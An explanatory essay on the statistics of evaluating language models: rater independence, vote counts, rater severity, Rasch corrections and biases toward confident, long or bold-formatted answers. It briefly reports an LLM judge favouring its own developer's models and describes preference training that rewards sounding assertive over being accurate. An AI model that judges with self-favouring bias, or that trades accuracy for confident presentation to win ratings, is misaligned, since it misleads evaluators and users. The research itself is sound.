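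Raters who see each other's scores become less independent. In *SummEval*, a public dataset of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, three experts scored the summaries twice and could see their colleagues' first scores in the second round. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) cites figures showing that their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. Some of the rise may reflect corrected mistakes, but some may reflect deference. To the extent that it reflects deference, the average of the second-round scores contains less independent information than an average of three independent scores would.

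An evaluator can also use the formula to decide whom to recruit. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that a crowd gains most when its members' errors are negatively correlated, meaning that one member tends to be too high where another is too low. They compare this to an investor buying an asset that does well when the others do badly. A less skilled rater with different habits can therefore improve an average more than a skilled one who resembles the existing raters. Recruiting people from varied backgrounds helps only to the extent that their errors also vary.

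### Majority votes

When raters choose between two answers, there are no scores to average, so evaluators often take the majority vote. By Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), if voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

With 25 raters, the majority is right when at least 13 are. If each rater is right with probability 0.6, the chance of this is

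Σ (from k = 13 to 25) C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25 − k) ≈ 0.85

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right. The same 25 people would be right only about 15% of the time if each had a 40% chance of being right. With 101 raters the figures move to about 98% and 2%. A larger vote settles on whatever most people would choose, whether or not it is correct.

Real evaluations contain some items that most raters judge correctly and others that most judge incorrectly. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time on 70% of items, but only 40% of the time on the other 30%, where a confident but false answer fools most of them. One rater gets 54% of all items right, and a majority vote of 25 raters gets about 64%. Adding more raters cannot raise this above 70%, and the remaining errors will look like firm consensus.

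Majority voting helps even less when raters' errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this effect with nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it would be from nine independent judges, who would almost never all be wrong together. When all nine LLM judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

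The judges in that experiment are at least a generation older than today's models, which may share more or fewer mistakes. For human raters on three such datasets, Kohli reports effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8. People therefore seem to err more independently than language models do, but the comparison is biased in people's favor. The human majority served as the answer key, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

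### How many votes separate two models

Votes also have to outweigh noise. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of votes that reveal which of two models people prefer. If δ is the gap between the better model's true win rate and 50%, the number is

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

This leaves out ties and gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A 60–40 preference takes about 260 votes and a 55–45 preference about 1,050. A 51–49 preference, like the one implied by the Arena scores of Google's top two models in November 2026, takes about 26,000 direct votes. (Arena also learns about a pair from each model's contests with others, so it can manage with fewer.)

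Close contests between models are common. Lee found that in six of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes in Chatbot Arena data, neither model won more than 60% of those votes. In an arena for computer code, 41% of pairs were this close. A study that finds no significant difference between two models has often just collected too few votes, so its result is weak evidence that they are equally good.

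Correlation between votes most affects these close comparisons. If the correlation is r, the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/r. A correlation of 0.001 therefore limits it to 1,000, so no number of actual votes can reliably detect a 55–45 preference, which needs 1,050. Lee found practically no correlation among votes on the same prompt, but this is mildly reassuring at best. Arena prompts seldom repeat, so there was little correlation of this kind to find, and Lee did not check for correlation among votes from the same person, although a few heavy users cast a large share of all votes.

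### More items or more ratings per item

A budget of 1,000 ratings could cover 1,000 items with one rating each or 100 items with ten each. Researchers write N for the number of items and K for the number of ratings per item, so the budget is N × K. Many datasets have three to five ratings per item, largely out of habit.

If the evaluator only needs an average score and every rating comes from a different person, the choice is simple. The variance of the average is

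σ_item² / N + σ_rating² / (N × K)

where σ_item is how much items differ in quality and σ_rating is how much ratings of one item differ. With a fixed budget the second term stays the same, so the best plan is as many items as possible with one rating each. This supports the arenas' practice of taking a single vote on each pair of answers.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reports a Google experiment that fits the prediction. Three professional translators marked errors in translation systems' output for each document. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and checked how often all the significant differences between systems in one study pointed the same way in another. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half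 as many documents. Having one person score every system's translation of a given document also helped, making the English–German rankings about twice as stable as under unrestricted assignment.

Publications by researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google instead recommend collecting more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) concludes that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many measures of performance. For one common measure, a test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that, for each of five datasets, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough on at least one measure, usually with more than ten per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a blog post for a wider audience, Korn and Welty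 (2026) say that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured. In these studies a model labels texts, for instance as toxic or harmless, and the researchers compare its labels with people's. One measure, accuracy, is how often the model matches the most common human label for each item. That label is the same whether people split 60–40 or 95–5, so extra ratings on an item soon stop helping. Other measures compare the full split of people's labels with the model's, and they need many ratings per item because a single rating reveals nothing about a split. In *Forest vs Tree*, accuracy gave its clearest result with one or two ratings per item on four of the five datasets, whereas a measure of the full split did so with between 40 and 240.

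The translation study averaged scores, which favors rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. It also had at most three ratings per document, and its raters were trained professionals. Riley and colleagues caution that their advice may suit untrained raters less well.

### What changes when the same people rate many items

These simulations, except for the translation study, treated every rating as if it came from a new person. The most detailed study to drop that assumption is *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), which used three datasets:

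- DICES: 350 chatbot conversations, with safety ratings from the same 123 people on every conversation.
- Toxicity: 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters, with the same raters working through each batch of 20 comments.
- D3code: 4,554 texts, with ratings for offensiveness from 4,309 people in 21 countries.

The researchers used bootstrap resampling, which builds many simulated datasets by drawing from a real one, with repeats allowed. They sampled items and then sampled raters in one of three ways. For DICES, they could draw one group of raters and use their ratings on every item, which preserves each person's habits across the dataset. For Toxicity, they could draw a group for each batch. For all three datasets, they could also draw new raters for each item, which discards the information about who rated what.

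Each simulated dataset served as the human standard for two simulated models. Model A's answers were a second draw of human ratings on the same items, so A was as good as a model could be. For Model B's answers, the researchers made a similar draw and randomly scrambled a fixed share of it. A sound test should show that A is better. The researchers repeated the process 1,000 times and calculated a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. They counted the difference as significant if the p-value was below 0.05.

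The table shows the smallest total budget that gave a significant result, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets. "Split" is the average difference between the model's label shares and the people's.

| Dataset and way of drawing raters | Accuracy, 30% scrambled | Split, 30% scrambled | Accuracy, 20% scrambled | Split, 20% scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, same raters throughout | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | not reached at 50,000 | 2,500 (100) |
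| DICES, new raters per item | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) | 25,000 (20) | 1,000 (80) |
| Toxicity, same raters per batch | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) | 5,000 (1) | 2,500 (10) |
| Toxicity, new raters per item | 500 (1) | 500 (9) | 1,000 (1) | 1,000 (8) |
| D3code, new raters per item | 10,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) | 25,000 (100) | 2,500 (100) |

Ignoring which rater gave each rating made the results look more certain than they should have. With 5,000 DICES ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 when the simulation kept raters' identities and 0.019 when it did not. On the harder test, with 20% of answers scrambled, an analysis that ignored identity would have found a significant difference at 25,000 ratings, while the analysis that kept identity found none at 50,000. As in the example of three people with 100 ratings each, a person's habits recur in everything they rate, so treating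 each rating as if it came from a different person counts the same habit as new evidence each time.

On Toxicity, keeping the batches together raised the budget needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The true factor could be anywhere from about two to ten, because the study tested only a few budgets and none between 1,000 and 2,500. Toxicity has only about five ratings per comment, so a simulated group of 20 raters repeats the same few people. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that such oversampling is a poor substitute for recruiting more people.

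The numbers in brackets are less certain than the direction of the effect. For DICES, a budget of 1,000 ratings with 100 per item covers only ten conversations. Ten can be enough in the simulation because model B's faults are spread at random across all the items. A real model might fail only on medical questions, and ten conversations could easily include none. For one set of job-related tweets, the best plan in *Forest vs Tree* for measuring the split used nearly the whole budget of 250 ratings on a single tweet. The recommendations also depend on the method. For accuracy on DICES, that paper's fitted distributions led to a recommendation of 1,000 ratings with one per item, while the later resampling of the actual ratings led to 5,000 with 40 per item.

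Developers who compare chatbots by preference votes should record who cast each vote, as this work does, and account for that in their analysis. The exact ratios come from toxicity and safety labels and may not apply to preference votes.

### Repeatable results can still be biased

All these studies test whether a second evaluation would give the same result as the first. A biased evaluation can pass that test because the bias will be there the second time too. Homan and colleagues state that their method estimates only sampling error and does not account for unrepresentative data. Riley and colleagues likewise warn that reducing the variance of a ranking could move it away from the true one.

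An evaluation of speech systems in India shows how readers could mistake a stable ranking for an unbiased one. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 120,000 pairwise votes from 1,915 native speakers of ten languages. They found that 100 to 200 raters were usually enough to reproduce the order of the systems, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. But they were comparing small samples with their own full leaderboard. Only 114 of their raters were in the group aged 40 to 65, and the other 94% or so were younger. If older listeners prefer slower, plainer voices, the full pool's ranking would miss that preference, and so would a ranking from 200 of the same raters.

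In *SummEval*, two groups of raters each produced reliable averages but measured different things. Five crowd workers rated the same 1,600 summaries as the three experts. Narayanan estimated the reliability of each group's average coherence rating, on a scale where 1 means that an equivalent group would reproduce it perfectly. Reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd workers, yet the correlation between the two averages was only 0.04. For consistency, fluency and relevance, the correlation was no higher than 0.07.

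The experts' ratings depended considerably on which system had written a summary, whereas the crowd workers' ratings depended partly on which news article it summarised and hardly at all on the system. Nobody has established why, though the difference in procedure may be partly responsible, since only the experts had a second round in which they could see their colleagues' scores. The results don't prove that the experts were right, but they do show that hiring another fifty crowd workers on the same terms would have been a poor way to rank the systems, because it would mainly have produced a more precise estimate of how the ratings varied with the article.

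## Raters who are harsher or more cautious than others

A severe rater scores nearly every answer lower than other people do, and a lenient one scores nearly every answer higher. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale, for example by giving only 3s, 4s and 5s out of 7, shows centrality. Both habits are individual biases in how a rater uses the scale, regardless of what the rater likes. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, note that researchers generally consider severity the most widespread and damaging of raters' habits. Even trained professionals differ in severity, and among the translators Riley and colleagues studied, one could rate an error as minor when another rated it as major.

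The invented scores below show how these habits differ from taste. Answers B and E use bullet points.

| Answer | Typical rater | Harsh rater | Cautious rater | Rater who dislikes bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The harsh rater takes a point off every answer but keeps the typical rater's order. The cautious rater squeezes a five-point range into two points, which hides some differences without reversing any. The rater who dislikes bullet points changes the order, so E is no longer the best answer. That rater's average is 3.8, close to the harsh rater's 3.6 and well below the typical 4.6, so an evaluator looking only at averages would call both severe. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs several people's scores for the same answers.

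### How a harsh rater can favour one model

Suppose two models are equally good, and a typical rater would give every answer from either of them a 5. One harsh rater gives 4s instead. If this person supplies 80% of the first model's ratings and 20% of the second's, the averages are

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2 and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.8

The second model seems to lead by 0.6 points. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same proportions would not change this gap, but would make it look more certain.

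The gap equals the rater's harshness multiplied by the difference between the two shares, 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6, so an evaluator can shrink it in two ways. Balanced assignment gives each rater the same share of every model's answers. If the harsh rater supplies half of each model's ratings, both averages are 4.5, which is too low but equal. The evaluator can also add raters until each supplies only a small share of the ratings. If the harsh rater supplies 8% of one model's ratings and 2% of the other's, and everyone else is typical, the gap falls to 0.06.

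Balancing raters across models reduces the effect of severity with far fewer raters than enlarging the pool. Suppose raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the earlier example of averaging, and each model has its own group of raters. Severity alone then produces a typical gap between the models' average scores of 0.36 points with ten raters per model and 0.11 with 100. The gap would be larger if one group worked under conditions that made all its members harsher. When each person rates both models equally often, severity cancels out even with a single rater.

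Riley and colleagues compared two ways of balancing the assignment of translations to raters. In the looser method, each rater scored the same number of translations from each system, but not necessarily of the same documents. This cancels a rater's general harshness, and it made rankings much more stable than unrestricted assignment did. In the stricter method, each rater scored every system's translation of the same document, which also cancels reactions to particular material, such as strictness about style in one subject area. The stricter method generally gave the most stable rankings.

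Centrality, the tendency to score near the middle of the scale, can still distort a balanced comparison. Suppose one rater gives model A a 7 and model B a 3, while two cautious raters each give A a 4 and B a 5. A wins on average, 5.0 to 4.3, although two of the three raters preferred B. Those two may have strongly preferred B but avoided extreme scores, or they may have found the answers close. Only their scores for other answers could show which.

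Pairwise comparison cancels severity but not taste. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, add a rater's liking for particular models to the Bradley-Terry formula. Leaving out their term for the order in which the answers appear, it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + λ_A − λ_B)))

where λ_A is how much this particular rater favours model A beyond its general score. The formula needs no severity term. Katoch and colleagues had LLM judges in mind, and estimated that GPT-4 favoured models from its own developer by 0.41 on a set of test conversations. That would turn an even contest into a 60% win rate.

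OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) first used ratings from 1 to 10. Two good raters would often put texts in roughly the same order but give them different scores, and raters' scores also drifted as the model's output changed, so OpenAI switched to asking which of several texts was best. Adding a "both are bad" option, as Chatbot Arena does, means that raters' severity can affect the results again.

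If an evaluator already has unbalanced ratings, a simple fix is to convert them to z-scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. In the table above, the typical and harsh raters would then have identical scores. Riley and colleagues found that this helped most when raters had been poorly assigned. But the conversion assumes every rater saw an equally good mix of answers. A fair rater who got the worst answers would look harsh, and the conversion would raise the scores of those bad answers to average.

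### The many-facet Rasch model

Examiners have long faced this problem with essays, since a student's mark can depend on who happens to read the script. Their usual statistical tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989 as an extension of Georg Rasch's model for tests. It estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the raters at the same time. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply this version to machine-written text:

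log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives a score of k instead of the next score down. The terms on the right are:

- θ_n, the quality of answer n.
- δ_i, the difficulty of criterion i. Raters may, for instance, give high marks for coherence more readily than for coverage.
- ρ_j, the severity of rater j.
- τ_jk, the threshold that rater j applies to the step from k − 1 to k.

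For example, an answer might have a quality of 2 on a criterion with a difficulty of 0.5. For a rater of average severity (ρ = 0) whose threshold between 6 and 7 is 0.5, the log-odds of giving a 7 rather than a 6 are 2 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 1, or odds of 2.7 to 1. For a severe rater (ρ = 1) with the same threshold, the odds are even.

A cautious rater may have average severity but a higher threshold for giving a 7. With a threshold of 2, the odds of giving a 7 rather than a 6 fall to 0.6 to 1. The rater's thresholds at the bottom of the scale are unusually low, so even poor answers often get more than a 1. Centrality, the tendency to prefer middle ratings, therefore spreads a rater's thresholds apart, and analysts measure it by the standard deviation of those thresholds. Simpler versions of the model give all raters the same thresholds, so they correct for severity but not for centrality. In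 two sets of essay ratings, Eckes and Jin found that severity was at most moderately correlated with centrality, so a search for harsh raters would have missed many of the cautious ones. Centrality also affected the students' rank order.

The model can separate quality from severity only if raters overlap. Suppose two raters have no answers in common, directly or through other raters. An analyst could add 1 to the first rater's severity and 1 to the quality of everything that person rated. Since the formula uses only the difference θ − ρ, every predicted probability would stay the same, and the data could not show which set of estimates was right. Winsteps, which publishes software for fitting the model, gives an example with two states. Californian raters give Californian students an average of 3.7, and New York raters give New York students 3.5. The Californian students may be better, or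 their raters may be more lenient. The program picks one of infinitely many equally likely solutions, according to the manual page *Subset connectedness*.

If two raters score the same answers on the same criterion, a persistent difference between their scores reflects their habits rather than the quality of the answers. Not every pair of raters has to share answers, because the model can compare Ann with Carla if each shares answers with Ben. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* warns that raters who are supposed to keep changing partners may not do so in practice, and advises checking the links between raters as soon as the first ratings arrive.

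*Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends having all raters score one common set of items when most items can have only one rating. OpenAI did something similar when it collected summary comparisons for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Most comparisons had only one rater each, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool.

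### A corrected ranking of summarisation systems

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed a different part of that project, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings covered 19 systems, counting human-written summaries and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. Only 371 summaries had scores from two or more people. On these, weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. It was this low partly because raters gave so many 7s. Most raters had severity estimates near zero, but three were fairly consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also stood out for keeping to the middle of the scale.

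The correction changed the order at the top. On plain averages, T5, a Google model trained on news summaries, ranked first among the trained models. Another model trained on news summaries came second, and an OpenAI model trained with human feedback on Reddit posts came third. After correction, two human-feedback models ranked above T5, all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that plain averages misrepresented the systems because some had lenient raters and others harsh or cautious ones. They point out that the leading human-feedback model's raters tended to be harsh and included Rater 10.

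That explanation is doubtful because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Centrality is a better candidate, since a rater who avoids 7s lowers the scores of good summaries more than those of mediocre ones, but it should have lowered T5's scores too. Some of the change in ranking also had nothing to do with raters, because a statistical model with no rater terms had already moved the human-feedback model from third to second among the trained models.

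Another reason to doubt the correction is that the researchers fitted a separate model for each system. They wanted one model that included the system as a further term, but the data could not support it. Separate fits can have different zero points, which makes their scores hard to compare. Each rater also gets a new severity estimate for every system, and these estimates varied. A rater who disliked one system's style would look severe in that system's fit, and the correction would discount a genuine opinion.

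No outside standard confirms that the corrected ranking is the true one. Both rankings come from the same 15 people, and the researchers call their results a proof of concept. New direct comparisons between T5 and the human-feedback models would be a useful test, because a rater's severity cannot affect them.

### Harshness that depends on the content

The standard model assumes that a rater is equally severe towards everything. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls this potentially unrealistic, because a rater may be biased against some subjects and not others. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, measured how far the assumption fails for language models that label hate speech. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from how respectful a comment was to whether it called for genocide. They fixed each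 comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from people's ratings, then estimated on the same scale how readily nine language models flagged comments.

All nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, flagged comments more readily than the median person. But each model's severity varied with the group that a comment targeted. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for the targeted group, 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group differed significantly from the model's general severity. Every model was more likely to flag comments about Muslims than its general severity predicted, and most were less likely to flag comments about gay people. Severity also depended on question order. Reversing the order nearly halved one model's odds of choosing a higher rating over the next one down, although the effect was significant only for the four least capable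 models.

Checking agreement alone would not have exposed all these problems. The models' ratings agreed well on the question about violence (alpha was 0.76), yet the estimated thresholds between its response options were out of order, a sign that the scale was not working as intended.

These results concern language models rating people's comments, and Sachdeva and Boudol say they have not demonstrated the method on judgements of model answers. The same extra terms could in principle measure whether a human rater rates bulleted answers or one chatbot more harshly. But each term needs more data per person, and most arena users cast too few votes to provide it.

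When ranking models, an evaluator can safely subtract a rater's general harshness, because it carries no information about which model is better. A rater's dislike of bullet points does carry information if part of the target population shares it, and subtracting it would remove those people's views from the score. An evaluator can identify such a preference statistically, but must still decide whether to count it.

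### What correction can replace

Severity correction can reduce the number of ratings each item needs, but it doesn't reduce the number of raters needed in the pool, because it measures each rater's severity only relative to the others. If three people rate everything and all three are harsh, the correction uses their average as the baseline, and the scores stay too low.

The earlier error formula shows how much correction can save. Suppose a pool contains J people, each answer gets K ratings from them, and the correction estimates their relative severity perfectly. The expected squared error of an answer's score is then about

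b² + σ_o² / J + σ_e² / K

The offsets now average out over the whole pool instead of over the few people who rated that answer. With the earlier values (a shared bias of 0.3, offsets of 0.8 and noise of 1.0), a pool of 100 and three ratings per answer, the typical error falls from 0.80 to 0.66. Five uncorrected ratings per answer would give about the same error, 0.65. If the pool has only three people and they all rate every answer, the error stays at 0.80.

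Correcting for rater severity helps less in practice than it would if severity were known, because severity has to be estimated from the limited number of items that raters have in common. DeMars and colleagues found that corrections based on a shared set of items left larger errors than having two raters score every item.

Correcting for severity also does not reduce noise. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a many-facet Rasch model to ratings from the three experts and five crowd workers in *SummEval*. Even after accounting for summary quality, rater severity and criterion difficulty, the model's predictions typically missed the actual ratings by 0.89 points on a five-point scale. More ratings per item would reduce the part of this error that is noise. In OpenAI's pairwise data, where severity cancels out, Stiennon and colleagues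 found that using the most common choice among three raters, instead of a single rater's choice, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

Katoch and colleagues make a stronger case for correction. In their simulations, a model that corrected for judges' biases usually recovered the true ranking from fewer judgements than plain averages did. In some unbalanced designs, plain averages did not match the model even with the most data tested. The true ranking is known in a simulation, however, and Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated at scale whether corrected scores from LLM judges measure the intended quality.

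Many evaluators cannot correct for severity because they have no record of who gave each rating. Cong and colleagues report that public summarisation datasets with repeated ratings and identifiable raters are extremely scarce. The choice of raters still matters after correction. In the same study, the rank correlation between corrected quality scores from *SummEval*'s human raters and those from seven LLM judges was 0.41 with all eight people and 0.69 with only the three experts. Both comparisons used scores already adjusted for severity, so differences in average harshness are unlikely to explain the gap.

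## Biases that most raters share

Correcting for rater severity doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share, and neither does hiring more raters of the same kind. Researchers suspect four such biases in particular: giving extra credit to answers that sound confident, run long, use bold text and lists, or agree with the user.

The common explanation for these biases is that checking an answer takes effort. Raters can see at a glance that an answer is long and neatly laid out, but they may need several minutes to find out whether it is true. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) suggests that raters therefore use surface properties as a shortcut. The shortcut does little harm when those properties accompany the quality that matters, but it misleads raters when a model produces the properties alone. Training on the raters' choices can push a model towards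 doing so.

### Confident answers and missed errors

People often assume that a confident speaker is knowledgeable, and Hosking and colleagues tested whether raters do the same with chatbots. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to make the models sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and gave no such instruction in a control condition. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the responses, and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. A third group rated how assertive the responses sounded, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. Because changing the tone might also change the number of real errors, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves.

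The table gives the percentage of responses with each kind of error. A response misrepresents the request if it distorts information the user supplied, such as a figure in the news article.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresents request, crowd workers | Misrepresents request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
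| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Sound assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

Crowd workers marked the most factual errors in the cautious responses, fewer in the ordinary ones and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of the researchers' ranking. They marked 57% as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious responses, 21% as many in the ordinary ones and 9% as many in the assertive ones.

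The evidence that the crowd missed errors is stronger than the evidence that errors actually increased. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per instruction, so the difference between error rates of 12.5% and 24.6% could be partly chance. They also knew what they were testing and concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The figures exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of responses under the cautious instruction.

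Assertive responses also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that assertiveness raises scores or that good answers sound more assertive. The correlation for complex language was 0.53, but complexity did not noticeably change how many factual errors the crowd reported.

In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested which errors affect an overall score. Crowd workers checked 900 responses for ten kinds of error, while other people scored the same responses by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects, so they are easy to miss in a single score. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no measurable effect, but they occurred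 in under 1% of responses.

Raters agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind, so the small effect of these errors may be due to unreliable detection rather than to people caring little about facts. If one group detects an error unreliably, its marks will predict another group's scores poorly, however much both groups value accuracy. Either way, a developer who trains on the scores gets the same result, because false statements barely lower the scores.

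Training on such scores could make models sound more confident without making them more accurate. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on a large set of human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the models also differed in other ways.

### Padding and lists

Longer answers often contain more information, so a rater who does not want to compare two answers point by point can use length as a rough sign of completeness. In the data from Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length until the responses became repetitive. Raters may have liked the length itself or the extra content.

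Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated length from content. They had GPT-4o lengthen answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena while changing nothing else. In one example, a ten-word sentence about exercise grew to 41 words that named the same three benefits. GPT-4o then shortened each long version, so that raters compared two rewrites and neither stood out as the original. Three people judged each pair and explained their choices in writing.

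Excluding ties, the majority of raters chose the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs. With so few pairs, this figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, but it is clearly below half. People also disliked needless jargon, choosing the more technical version in 20.9% of pairs. Reward models that other developers had trained on preference data favored the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and the more technical version in 47.5%. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to treat length as a sign of thoroughness and technical terms as a sign of quality. A reward model can therefore have a bias that careful raters lack, and changing the rater pool may do little to fix it.

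This result comes from careful raters, who had to justify every choice and compared versions that differed in just one respect. An arena visitor who skims two long answers on an unfamiliar subject may well give more credit for length than these raters did.

Layout had a much larger effect than length. The reward models preferred the more structured version of an answer, such as one with a numbered list, in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. The pattern is weaker in ordinary preference data because the answers there differ in many ways at once. In 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time.

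Raters may prefer formatted answers because headings, lists and bold text show them where the important points are, which educational psychologists call signalling. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies in support of this idea. The meta-analysis found that such cues helped people to remember and apply what they read and made learning feel less demanding. Those studies were about teaching materials, so they do not show how people choose between two chatbots, but they do suggest that preferring a clear layout is not merely a weakness of inattentive raters.

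### Bold text in the French arena

Zilinskas and colleagues measured how much presentation matters in real votes. They used 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner, from the July 2026 data release of Compar:IA, the French government's arena. Because some people continue the conversation after voting, the researchers reconstructed each pair of answers as it stood at the moment of the vote. They counted bold passages, headers, list items, code blocks and emoji, and measured length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary.

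They then added these features to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)))

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' scores, each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, measured in standard deviations, and each γ is the weight of that feature. If A's answer has one standard deviation more bold text than B's and the other features match, the odds that A wins are multiplied by e^γ. Because each language model has its own score, the weight for bold text does not merely reflect popular models using more of it.

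The next table shows how much the odds of winning rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in each formatting feature. The first two columns use 137,113 votes, and the last uses the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available.

| Feature | Considered alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
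| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

A 19% rise in the odds raises the win rate in an even contest from 50% to 54.3%, and an 11% rise raises it to 52.6%. These gains equal about 30 and 18 points on the leaderboard scale. The advantage is small in any one vote, but a model that always used that much more bold text than its rivals would have it in every vote. That could change the model's rank where scores are as close as those at the top of Arena's leaderboard.

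Most of the figures shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. Long answers usually have more lists and more bold text, so the regression has to divide the association with winning among these features. The division is partly arbitrary, so the table cannot show how many votes a model would gain by only adding bold text to an answer. Length raised the odds of winning by 8.3% in the full analysis. The association was much stronger among shorter answers (44.6%) than among longer ones (6.3%), as one would expect if short answers often leave something out.

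Vocabulary variety had a larger effect than any formatting feature in the full analysis, at 16.8%. The researchers measured it as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on an answer's length. Variety may partly reflect content, because more specific answers use more distinct terms. Readability and average sentence length made little difference.

Bold text mattered less to people who had talked with the models for longer. In the analysis of formatting alone, one standard deviation more bold text raised a model's odds of winning by 30.1% when people voted after a single exchange and by 7.4% after several. People may have relied less on appearance once they had seen more of each model's work. But they chose whether to continue, so the difference may also arise because those who did had different questions or habits.

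Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. The adjusted and unadjusted scores were still correlated at 0.93. The published data do not identify voters, so the researchers could not check whether a few frequent voters who prefer bold text account for part of the result.

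### When style is part of the quality

Models that used more bold text, lists and headers had higher unadjusted scores, with a correlation of 0.60. This could be because raters reward presentation even when the content does not deserve it, in which case adjusting for presentation removes a bias. But it could also be because better models organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment takes away credit they earned.

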